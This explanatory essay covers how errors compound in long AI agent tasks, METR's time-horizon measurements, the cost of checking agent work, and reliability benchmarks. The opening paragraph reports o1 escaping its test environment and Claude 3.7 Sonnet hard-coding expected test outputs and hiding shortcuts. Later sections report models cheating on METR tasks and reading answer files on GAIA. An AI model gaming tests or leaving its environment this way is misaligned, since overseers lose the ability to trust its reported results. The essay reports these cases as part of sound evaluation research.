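The evidence about goals is harder to interpret. *Aren't AIs just tools?* recounts that o1 got out of its test environment to repair a broken test, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, sometimes cheated on coding problems. It would return the exact values the tests expected instead of writing a general solution, and some users said it hid these shortcuts in other files. The developers wanted working code, but training had apparently rewarded passing the tests. This is a small example of what Soares described, a system that pursues something close to the intended goal and works around obstacles to reach it.

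In both cases the model was still working on the task it had received, and the misplaced aim made sense only within that task. The page's broader conclusion is that AIs become "more driven" as training makes them more effective. The cases support the claim that developers cannot get exactly the behaviour they want, but give much less support to the claim that an agent will keep a goal of its own from one job to the next and defend it against new instructions.

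Training doesn't determine whether people will leave agents unsupervised. A company may train a model to work alone for a day, but a customer may still read every step. That will depend partly on how often the agent makes mistakes. An error rate that hardly matters for one action can ruin a job of several hundred.

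## How errors add up over long tasks, and what time-horizon tests show

Booking a conference trip might take an agent 70 actions, counting every page it opens and every box it fills in. An agent that gets each action right 99 times in 100 has only about an even chance of finishing the booking without a mistake. People who think long tasks are a barrier of their own usually have this buildup of errors in mind. An agent could do very well on short tasks and still be useless for a job that takes all day.

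If each step succeeds with the same probability *p*, the steps are independent, and the agent never repairs an error, a job of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. The chance of success falls to one half when *n* is ln 0.5 / ln *p*, which is about 69 steps when *p* is 0.99 and about 693 when *p* is 0.999. For small error rates, this is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so an agent that halves its error rate can take on jobs about twice as long with the same chance of success. The table shows how many steps an agent can take at three required success rates.

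| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | fewer than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

An agent that improves from 99% to 99.9% accuracy on each step can do jobs ten times as long with the same chance of success. Someone who saw only the single-step scores might conclude that progress had stalled, because the improvement looks tiny. A user who wants a 99% chance of success on a whole job, instead of 50%, has to cut the job to about a sixty-ninth of its length.

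On these assumptions, an agent fails more often at long tasks because the same errors it makes on short tasks have more chances to occur, so greater accuracy helps with both. Length would be a separate barrier only if something else also went wrong as a task went on.

### Errors an agent repairs, and errors that spread

Many mistakes don't ruin a task, though the formula assumes they all do. An agent that types the wrong date may see an odd total on the next page and go back to fix it. Suppose the agent still makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten before they do any harm. Lasting mistakes then occur on 0.1% of steps, and the task it has an even chance of finishing grows from 69 steps to about 693. Apart from the time spent on repairs, this is the same improvement as making a tenth as many mistakes.

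How many mistakes an agent can catch depends on the job as well as the agent. If a program fails its tests, the agent learns that something is wrong and can undo the last change. If it buys a non-refundable ticket for the wrong date, it may get no warning, and noticing later doesn't bring the money back. So the same model should manage much longer jobs in software or mathematics than in work where errors are hard to see or undo.

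Checks partway through a job can save a lot of work. If a job has four parts and the agent gets each part right half the time, one attempt in 16 gets the whole job right. When only the finished job is checked, the agent therefore does 64 parts' worth of work on average for each success. When each part is checked before the next begins, the agent needs two attempts per part on average, or eight parts' worth of work in all. A person could do this checking, which would come close to directing the agent step by step. Good automatic tests could do it with nobody present.

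Errors can also make further errors more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested language models on a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired words with numbers. On each turn, they named some of the words, and the model had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. Small models that handled a single turn almost perfectly still lost the correct total much sooner than larger models did.

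Accuracy on each turn also fell as the task went on, and the growing length of the text explained only part of the drop. When Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes on later turns, and making the models larger did not fix this. Models that reasoned at length before answering largely avoided the effect and could carry out much longer sequences of steps.

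This is some of the better evidence that length itself makes a task harder, because a nearly perfect score on one turn was a poor guide to how long a model would stay accurate. But the remedies were larger models and more reasoning, which developers were already pursuing. The task was also artificial, since most agents can write and run the few lines of code needed to keep the running total without error.

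### How METR measures a time horizon

Nobody can say how many steps it takes to fix a software bug, so the formula is hard to apply to real work. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person instead. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), with colleagues at METR, introduced the method, and METR now applies it like this:

1. METR assembles a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has a clear result that a program can score.
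2. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and resources as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, a kind of average that a few very slow attempts distort less. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.
3. It connects the AI model to a scaffold, which is software that lets the model run commands and keeps it going from one step to the next. The agent tries every task six times, within limits on time and on the amount of text it may produce. Reviewers then look for runs in which it cheated, and rescore them.
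4. It fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task, and finds the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

The curve has two unknowns for each model:

ln(odds of success) = β × log₂(*h* / *t*)

Here *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the model's 50% horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the right-hand side is zero, so the odds of success are even. The slope, β, measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the average slope on the original tasks is roughly 0.6, so each doubling of a task's length divides the odds of success by about 1.8. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one. Going from even odds to four to one takes ln 4 / 0.6, or about 2.3, halvings of the task's length, so a typical 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon.

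A model's two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. METR wants long tasks that nobody could easily split up, such as debugging a complex system where each fix uncovers another problem, so solving a thousand one-hour problems does not count as a thousand-hour task. The people METR timed were new to each project, so it compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

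### Do AI agents have a half-life?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simple explanation of METR's data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He supposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. This is the *p*ⁿ formula with minutes in place of steps. An agent's chance of completing a task of length *t* is then 2 to the power of −*t*/*h*, where *h* is the agent's half-life, so the chance halves every time the task grows by *h*. An agent with a two-hour half-life would succeed at half of two-hour tasks, a quarter of four-hour tasks and about 6% of eight-hour tasks.

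The term "half-life" comes from radioactive decay, where an atom that has lasted a thousand years is no more likely to decay tomorrow than a new one. An agent halfway through a job would face the same risk of failing in the next minute as it did at the start. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, a version of the same essay, explains this by treating a task as a series of steps, any of which could end the attempt.

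If an agent's failure rate is constant, as Ord's model assumes, its 80% horizon is log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32, times its 50% horizon (the half-life), however good the agent is. METR first put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. METR published an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, so the model's prediction seems to be too high by a factor of more than three.

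METR has since revised the 27-minute figure, after enlarging its task set and correcting a mistake in its curve-fitting. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page that quotes METR's data file as of October 2026, gives Opus 4.5 an 80% horizon of 49 minutes, with a 95% range of 21 to 105. If the failure rate were constant, the revised 50% horizon of 4.9 hours would imply an 80% horizon of about 95 minutes. That is inside the range, so the results for this model alone don't rule out a constant failure rate.

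It looks worse across all six recent models for which Metavert lists both horizons. The last column below multiplies the 50% horizon by Ord's factor of 0.32.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon (95% range) | 80% horizon under a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 min (21–105) | 95 min |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 min (32–132) | 114 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 min (27–170) | 232 min |
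| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 min (52–159) | 124 min |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 min (24–109) | 110 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 186 min (96–402) | 336 min |

Every measured value is below the prediction, though only Opus 4.6's is far enough below to clearly rule the prediction out. The six results aren't independent, because all the models attempted the same tasks. But the average slope of 0.6 is also evidence against the prediction, since a ratio of 0.32 would need a slope of about 0.85.

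Ord has accepted the correction, and concludes in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that an agent's risk of failing in the next minute probably falls the longer it has gone without failing. If so, agents do worse than the half-life model predicts on tasks shorter than their 50% horizon and better on longer ones.

Gus Hamilton made the correction by refitting the data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying survival times. It replaces *t*/*h* in Ord's formula with (*t*/*h*) to the power κ. When κ = 1, the rate is constant, and when κ is lower, the risk of failure falls as the task goes on. *The Half-Life Tax*, an interactive model of what agents cost, reports Hamilton's values of κ as about 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models. These values imply an 80% horizon between 0.15 and 0.28 times the 50% horizon, and five of the six models in the table fall in that range.

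The risk could decline because an agent is most likely to go wrong at the start, when it can misunderstand the assignment, or because it gets better at repairing errors once it knows the project. The decline could also be purely statistical. Tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, and an agent fails early on those it can't do, so the attempts still running after an hour are mostly on tasks that suited the agent from the beginning.

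METR's results for GPT-5 support the statistical explanation. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at around a third, always failed at around a third and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had a 50% chance of success, it would succeed six times out of six on only one task in 64. Many failures that look like chance errors adding up over many steps probably happen because the model lacks a particular skill.

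What people can delegate depends on whether failures are random or concentrated in particular tasks. If they are random, any long job is at risk, and users would have to keep jobs short or add checks. If they are concentrated in particular tasks, a user who has learned which tasks an agent can do could already delegate some jobs well beyond its 80% horizon. But it is hard to learn this from an average, and the user would still have to guess whether the agent can do a new kind of job.

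One finding does suggest that length is a particular problem for AI systems. The same source gives a κ of about 0.37 for humans, which means their success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer. On tasks four times as long as those they complete half the time, people would succeed about 31% of the time, and an AI with a κ of 0.75 would succeed about 14% of the time. Larger models fail less often than smaller ones, but their κ is not systematically different. If this holds up, AI progress has shifted the success curve towards longer tasks without making its shape more like the human one. But the finding rests on one reanalysis, and the shape of the human curve depends on how METR's contractors behaved when they got stuck.

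### From 50 minutes to 27 hours

METR introduced the measure in March 2025 and put the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, at around 50 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster in 2024.

In January 2026 METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models, using 228 tasks instead of 170. The doubling time since 2023 was 131 days on the new set, compared with 165 on the old one. Some of that difference came from the choice of tasks. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the growth trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. Since 2024, the doubling time has been shorter on both sets, at 109 days on the old and 89 on the new.

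By the spring, METR was running out of hard enough tasks. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and METR marks any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable, including the 17.4-hour estimate for Mythos Preview. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete.

Cheating then made the measurements harder to interpret. In June METR declined to endorse any time-horizon figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model had cheated on tasks. According to Metavert, the model's horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. An earlier METR review had found that at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. An employer who relied on an automatic check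 for similar work would have accepted those results too.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses new and harder tasks. It reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. At that pace, horizons grow about tenfold each year, compared with a little over threefold when they double every seven months. Had the seven-month trend continued from 50 minutes in March 2025, the best models would have reached about six hours by November 2026. The comparison with 27 hours is rough because the tasks have changed, but the gap is large.

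Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation, but did less well at work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and that METR staff found none of the designs useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on such hard-to-score work too, but there is no equivalent of the 27-hour figure for it.

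*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examines whether the trend could be an artefact of the method by allowing for errors in the human times, which METR treats as exactly known. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves changed much more. Taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An untested possibility is that METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would make the times for those tasks too short and could make the doubling time itself wrong.

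So the speed of progress is better established than the level at any one time. This matters for forecasts because, if time horizons keep doubling steadily, requiring higher reliability delays when models can handle tasks of a given length. On METR's average slope, the 80% horizon trails the 50% horizon by 2.3 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would take about eight months to reach 80% success on tasks where they now succeed 50% of the time. The same curve puts the 99% horizon 7.7 doublings behind the 50% horizon, or a little over two years. For a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the 99% horizon would currently be about eight minutes.

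The 99% figures are only illustrations, since METR has not measured success at that level and the curve may have the wrong shape there. If an agent always fails at 2% of short tasks for reasons that training doesn't fix, it will never reach 99% on short tasks. The lag also varies between models. Opus 4.6 has about twice the 50% horizon of GPT-5.2 but almost the same 80% horizon, 70 minutes compared with 66, although the true ordering could differ within the error ranges.

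### Do general capability scores predict time horizons?

If long tasks required some special ability, models with high scores on ordinary tests should sometimes do badly on them. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Naam reports that among the models in METR's sample, about five points on this index corresponded to a doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, a model that gained 15 points could do tasks eight times as long at the same success rate. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal version of the index to estimate that the most powerful models available can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

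The rule is evidence against a separate barrier to long tasks, at least for the kind of task that METR sets. Whatever raised models' general scores also let them finish longer tasks, without anyone having to solve long tasks as a separate problem. This held even at an 80% success rate, where a distinct reliability problem might have begun to show.

But this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because newer models tend to improve at everything together. A better test is whether the index and the time horizon speed up and slow down together. Both sped up in 2024, but Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the index to April and a 40% acceleration in time horizons to October. If five index points always corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon, the two would have accelerated at the same time and by the same proportion. Both estimates are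 uncertain, so this shows only that the two measures are loosely related.

The index and the horizon also draw on similar kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* connects the speed-up to the arrival of reasoning models and notes that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are hard to verify. Programming and mathematics suit reinforcement learning because a program can check the results, and they are also convenient for test builders. A model trained heavily on such work will improve on both measures, even if it gets no better at handling an ambiguous request from a client. Naam finds that the horizons predicted from the index are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal work.

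So improvements in general capability have let models move from short checkable tasks to long ones with no obvious extra obstacle. Moving from checkable tasks to messy ones may be harder, and neither measure was designed to test this.

### What METR's tests leave out

METR acknowledges that its estimates are very uncertain. The 95% range for Opus 4.6 is about 5 to 61 hours, so the model could be only slightly better than its predecessors or several times better. The main reason is that METR has too few long tasks. In the January revision, it had 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had timed people on only five of them, relying on estimates for the rest. The scaffold can also affect the results. METR measured horizons of 122 and 164 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 using two different scaffolds, although the ranges overlap widely.

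The tasks are also much tidier than most jobs. Real work tends to involve other people, background knowledge that nobody wrote down, and standards that are hard to put into a test. METR found in its first study that agents did worse on messier tasks. It later asked the maintainers of several software projects to review code changes that AI agents had written, all of which had passed the projects' automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them, according to METR's *Notes*. If a change passes the tests but someone has to spend an hour rewriting it, the company has not fully delegated the work.

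This may be why results from actual workplaces look less impressive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026, agents at the company succeeded on their own at an estimated 46% of research tasks that were two to four hours long. Public models at the time had horizons many times that long in METR's tests.

Horizons also differ greatly between fields. METR found similar exponential growth outside software but at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. An AI system could therefore have a 27-hour horizon in programming and a horizon of a few minutes in some other job. If horizons double at the same rate in every field, a field where they are a hundred times shorter than in programming is about seven doublings behind, or two years at the current pace. The lag would be much longer if progress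 there is slower, which may well be the case where results can't be checked automatically.

Mistakes in these tests have no consequences outside the test environment. An agent that stops halfway and explains that it is stuck gets the same mark as one that deletes the project's files, because both have failed the task. An employer deciding whether to leave an agent alone overnight would treat them very differently. The employer can use a horizon of 27 hours at 50% success to estimate how often the agent will fail on the hardest tasks, but not how much damage a failure will do.

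## Tests of reliability and of when work can go unchecked

How often an agent can fail before it needs a supervisor depends on what a failure costs and what a check costs. Suppose a clerk in a travel office can check one of an agent's bookings for *v* dollars and catches every error, while an error that nobody catches costs *L* dollars. If the agent gets a booking right with probability *p*, each unchecked booking loses (1 − *p*)*L* on average. Leaving it unchecked therefore pays when

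(1 − *p*)*L* < *v*

Suppose checking an agent's work costs $20 each time. If an error wastes a $500 plane ticket, skipping the check saves money only when the agent gets more than 96% of bookings right. If an error in a conference venue contract costs $100,000, the agent has to get more than 99.98% of contracts right. An agent that is right 99% of the time at both jobs should book flights unchecked, because the office saves $20 per booking and loses an average of $5 to errors, but it shouldn't sign venue contracts unchecked, because errors would cost an average of $1,000 per contract.

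Skipping a check is worthwhile if the loss from a failure is no more than the cost of the check divided by the failure rate. A model can therefore merit autonomy in one job and not in another, even if it is equally good at both.

| Success rate | Largest loss at which skipping a $20 check pays |
|---|---|
| 90% | $200 |
| 99% | $2,000 |
| 99.9% | $20,000 |
| 99.99% | $200,000 |

Each time the failure rate falls tenfold, the agent can work unchecked on jobs with ten times as much at stake. If nothing else mattered, autonomy would spread gradually from jobs where mistakes do little harm to jobs where they do more, with no single moment when AI systems became reliable enough in general.

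### When checks are cheap, or miss things

When checking gets cheaper, the clerk should check more of the agent's bookings, but can also save money by using a much less reliable agent. If a check costs $2 instead of $20, skipping it saves money only if the agent gets more than 99.6% of flights right. Now suppose that booking by hand takes $60 of the clerk's time, running the agent costs $1, and the clerk redoes every booking that fails the check. With a $20 check, the agent saves money if it succeeds more than 35% of the time, and a $2 check lowers that threshold to 5%.

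An automatic check can also make the clerk unnecessary. Suppose a program compares each booking with the traveller's calendar and catches nine errors in ten, which the agent then fixes. The agent can then do without the clerk's $20 check if it gets 60% of flights right at the first attempt, instead of 96%. For the venue contract, the requirement falls from 99.98% to 99.8%. In programming and mathematics, tests and proof checkers can serve as the automatic check.

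Human reviewers also miss errors. If the clerk catches only half of them, a check is worth half as much, and skipping it on a $500 ticket saves money once the agent is right 92% of the time. An office that overestimates how many errors its reviewers catch will therefore keep paying for checks after they stop being worthwhile.

The loss *L* is an average, so rare disasters can account for most of it. If every error cost $100, an agent with an 80% success rate could skip the $20 check. If one error in a hundred costs $100,000 instead, the average rises to about $1,100 and the required success rate to about 98%. An estimate of *L* based on past errors will probably be too low, because the worst errors may not have happened yet.

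It is also hard to know *p*. An agent would have to make about 75 bookings in a row without an error to show, with 95% confidence, that it fails less than 4% of the time. To show a rate below 0.02%, it would need about 15,000. An office that hires three venues a year will never collect that much evidence, so it may go on checking an agent that has been good enough for years. An outsider would think the office was limiting what the agent is allowed to do, when the office only lacks evidence that the agent is reliable enough.

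### Twelve measures of reliability

Most tests of agents report only the share of tasks the agent got right on a single attempt, which leaves out most of what the travel office needs to know. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the rest in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. The Princeton University group includes Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who also argue that institutions will set the pace of AI's effects. The paper takes four dimensions of reliability from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and splits them into twelve measures.

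| Dimension | How the group tested it | What they found in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (4 measures) | Ran every task five times and compared the results, the actions, their order and the cost | Little improvement |
| Robustness (3) | Made a fifth of the agent's calls to other software go wrong, changed data formats, and reworded each instruction five ways | Most models cope with faults and new formats; rewording still throws some of them off |
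| Predictability (3) | Asked the agent, after each task, how confident it was that it had succeeded | Average confidence is closer to the real success rate, but agents are not consistently better at picking out their own failures |
| Safety (2) | Had another language model read the record for broken rules and judge how serious they were | Far fewer broken rules; wrong charges and refunds are the most common |

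Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 questions that require the agent to browse the web, open files and reason over several steps. The other, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer-service desk, where the agent talks to customers, changes bookings and issues refunds. The group used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found mistakes in the remaining 24.

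Over those 24 months accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which averages results over both benchmarks, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% across models, but reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

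The comparison makes reliability look further behind accuracy than it is, because the weakest model scores 0.69 on reliability while failing five tasks in six. The most reliable model closes more than half of the remaining 0.31 gap to a perfect score, and its failure rate is about 70% lower than the weakest model's. Reliability is therefore behind accuracy, but not far behind, when each is measured by the share of its shortfall that has been removed. The two are also closely correlated, at about 0.92 across the 15 models.

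The weakest model starts so high partly because of how the group measured robustness. They divided an agent's accuracy under difficult conditions by its accuracy under normal ones, so an agent that rarely succeeds can still score high by keeping nearly all of its few successes. The weakest model scored 0.92, which left almost no room for improvement in robustness, a third of the overall score. Predictability, another third, nearly doubled from 0.43 to around 0.8. Consistency, the final third, barely changed.

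### An agent can be consistently wrong

One of the four consistency measures is the easiest to interpret and the most relevant to the travel office. It shows whether an agent that succeeds at a task today will succeed at the same task tomorrow. For each task, Rabanser and colleagues take the share of the five runs that succeeded, *p*, and calculate

(2*p* − 1)²

An agent scores 1 on a task if it succeeds all five times or fails all five times. It scores 0.36 if it succeeds four times, and 0.04 if it succeeds two or three times. Its outcome consistency is its average score over all tasks.

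Rabanser and colleagues describe their dimensions of reliability as independent of raw capability, but that can't be strictly true of this consistency measure, because high enough accuracy guarantees a high score. The average of the squares of a set of numbers is never less than the square of their average, so an agent with overall accuracy *a* must score at least (2*a* − 1)². The minimum is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%.

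The same formula gives high scores to very weak agents. On the tracker, outcome consistency is 0.80 for the model with 16.7% accuracy, 0.55 for one with 50.3% and 0.87 for one with 79.0%. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists a model that answered only 12.9% of questions correctly but still scored 0.84, the same as three models with accuracies between 68% and 80%. The weak model was consistent because it nearly always failed. If a developer's models improved from useless to good, this score would first fall and then recover. This explains at least part of the apparent lack of progress.

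Rabanser and colleagues argue that high capability ensures reliability only close to perfect accuracy, and that current models are far from it. Of two equally accurate agents, one may fail the same tasks every time while the other fails different tasks each time. In their data, two models with accuracies of 68.5% and 62.8% on GAIA had outcome consistencies of 0.84 and 0.60, a far larger difference than the gap in accuracy would suggest.

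As with long tasks, if an office knows which bookings an agent always gets wrong, it can let the agent handle the others. But if the agent fails at random on one booking in five, the office can't trust it with any $500 ticket.

But random failures, unlike fixed ones, can be reduced by spending more on computing. If the randomly failing agent works out each booking seven times and the office takes the majority answer, the result is right about 97% of the time, which is good enough for the $500 ticket. This works only if the failures are independent and the agent waits for the vote before acting. Otherwise, an airline's agent might refund the same customer seven times.

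The consistency scores are also sensitive to small choices in method. The preprint's formula mistakenly gave zero to every task with mixed results, an error that outside readers pointed out. An older version of Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench therefore shows scores between 0.31 and 0.77. With the corrected formula, the three models with separate τ-bench pages on the tracker score between 0.76 and 0.83. The corrected formula is slightly generous, since an agent that succeeded at random half the time would score an average of 0.2 over five runs, not 0.

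The group also fixed several faults in the GAIA setup. Agents had access to a folder containing the answers, and in many cases they had looked up answers on websites that republish the benchmark. Another fault made agents fail every task that came with an Excel spreadsheet, which the formula counts as perfect consistency.

### Fewer broken rules, but little warning of failure

An agent that breaks the rules less often is safer even if its consistency score stays the same. On the tracker, Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports that Anthropic's small 2024 model broke at least one rule in 64% of customer-service tasks, for example by refunding too much or failing to verify a customer's identity. *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 6% for OpenAI's 2026 model. By the decision rule, skipping a $20 check would have saved money with Claude 3 Haiku only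 if a broken rule cost less than about $31. With GPT-5.5, the limit is about $312.

The average severity of the remaining violations fell only slightly, from 0.7 to 0.6 on a scale where the most serious kind counts as 1. Progress may also have slowed, since *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports a violation rate of 5% for that earlier OpenAI model. With only 26 tasks, the difference between 5% and 6% is not meaningful, and the test is far too small to estimate how often an agent does something catastrophic. The violations were judged by a language model, GPT-4o, which could have missed some or misjudged their severity.

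An office could accept a fairly high failure rate if it knew in advance which bookings were likely to fail, because it could check those and let the rest through. Rabanser and colleagues suggest, for example, acting on the half of the results in which the agent is most confident and sending the others to a person. This requires confidence scores that separate likely failures from likely successes, not just scores that are accurate on average. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help the clerk choose which bookings to check.

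The relevant measure is the probability that an agent reports more confidence after a randomly chosen success than after a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. On GAIA, the weakest model scored 0.73 and the most accurate only 0.57. The three most accurate models would have scored better on predictability overall if they had always reported their own average success rate as their confidence.

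This is the study's most convincing sign of something that capability has not improved. It may have an innocent explanation, though. An agent that notices a mistake can often fix it, so the failures that remain in a good agent's work are mostly the ones it didn't notice. If so, its confidence would become less informative as its work got better. High accuracy doesn't rule out good self-assessment, since the model with 68.5% accuracy on GAIA scored 0.80 on this measure and was also almost perfectly calibrated.

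Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants spread widely despite being unreliable because programmers review what they write. They recommend demanding more reliability as autonomy increases, and say that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be a useful assistant but unacceptable on its own. That is right when mistakes are expensive. But if a mistake costs $50 and a check costs $20, the same agent should work alone, because its mistakes would cost an average of $5 per task.

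### Twenty edits that nobody checks

Documents are a good test of unchecked work because an AI system's error in one edit stays in the file for the next. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) of Microsoft Research simulated this kind of work. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, contains 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and sheet music.

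Experts would have needed a great deal of time to judge every edit, so Laban and colleagues chose edits that can be reversed. In one task, a model splits a non-profit organisation's ledger into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, it merges the files back into one ledger in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the merged ledger matches the original. Each test had ten such round trips, or 20 edits, and nobody corrected the model's work between edits.

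A separate program for each field compares the final document with the original. For a recipe, ingredients and steps each count for 40% of the score, and tips for 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score a lot, while writing 0.2 kilograms doesn't lower it.

All 19 models damaged the documents. The three best lost 25% on average, and all 19 together averaged a 50% loss. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a field if it still scores at least 98% after 20 edits. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was ready in 11 of the 52 fields. Python programming was the only field in which most models were ready (17 of 19). The table shows seven of the models. A large failure is a loss of at least ten points in a single round trip.

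| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with at least one large failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 14.7% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9% | 49.5% | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 48.3% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 66.1% | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 38% |

Large failures explain about 80% of the total damage. Models completed some round trips almost perfectly and then lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single one. Better models mainly went longer before a large error, rather than making fewer small ones. A good start is therefore weak evidence about the rest, and someone who checks only the first few edits may miss the large failures. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, scored 91.5% and 91.1% after two edits but finished at 48.3% and 64.1%.

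Gemini 3.1 Pro had a large failure in 6.5% of first round trips, which consist of two edits. If a check costs $20, checking after those two edits is worthwhile only if a large failure costs more than about $300. After 20 edits, 38% of runs contained a large failure, so a check at the end is worthwhile if a failure costs more than about $50. If a failure costs between those two amounts, it makes sense to let the same model make two edits to the same document unchecked, but not twenty.

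The damage built up more slowly than a constant failure rate would imply. If GPT-5.4 had lost the same share in every round trip as in the first, it would have finished at about 56% instead of 71.5%. This resembles the falling risk of failure in METR's data on time horizons, but it could also be because most sets had fewer than ten pairs of edits, so the models repeated some. When Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 edits, GPT-5.4 fell below 60% and was still getting worse.

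Scores were also lower on longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens (units of text a little shorter than a word) and 59.9% on documents of about 10,000. Leaving out irrelevant files raised its score on the standard test from 71.5% to 77.8%. An office could easily split up long files and give the model only what it needs.

### How much the document test proves

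"Lost 25% of the content" means that a weighted score fell, not that a quarter of the words disappeared. The 98% threshold is the same for every field, although a wrong figure in a ledger can matter much more than a weak sentence in a short story. Under the decision rule, each field would have its own threshold, so some of the 41 fields in which Gemini was not ready might pass.

The test conditions were more restrictive than those in most offices. Each edit was a separate session, the model could not see the original document after changing it, and in the main test it had to rewrite documents in full instead of editing them with software. Laban and colleagues also tested four OpenAI models with tools for reading and writing files and running code. All four did worse with these tools than without them, by six points on average, though the gap for GPT-5.4 was only three. Laban and colleagues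 say this was a basic setup, not a state-of-the-art agent.

A better setup can greatly improve a model's performance. Princeton University researchers report on their *CORE-Bench Hard* page that Claude Opus 4.5 was far better at reproducing the results of scientific papers when it ran inside Claude Code instead of their own software. After correcting some grading errors as well, they declared the benchmark solved. Rabanser and colleagues also used only one setup per benchmark and had not yet tried Claude Code or Codex, its OpenAI counterpart. Both studies may therefore understate what a company could get from the same models.

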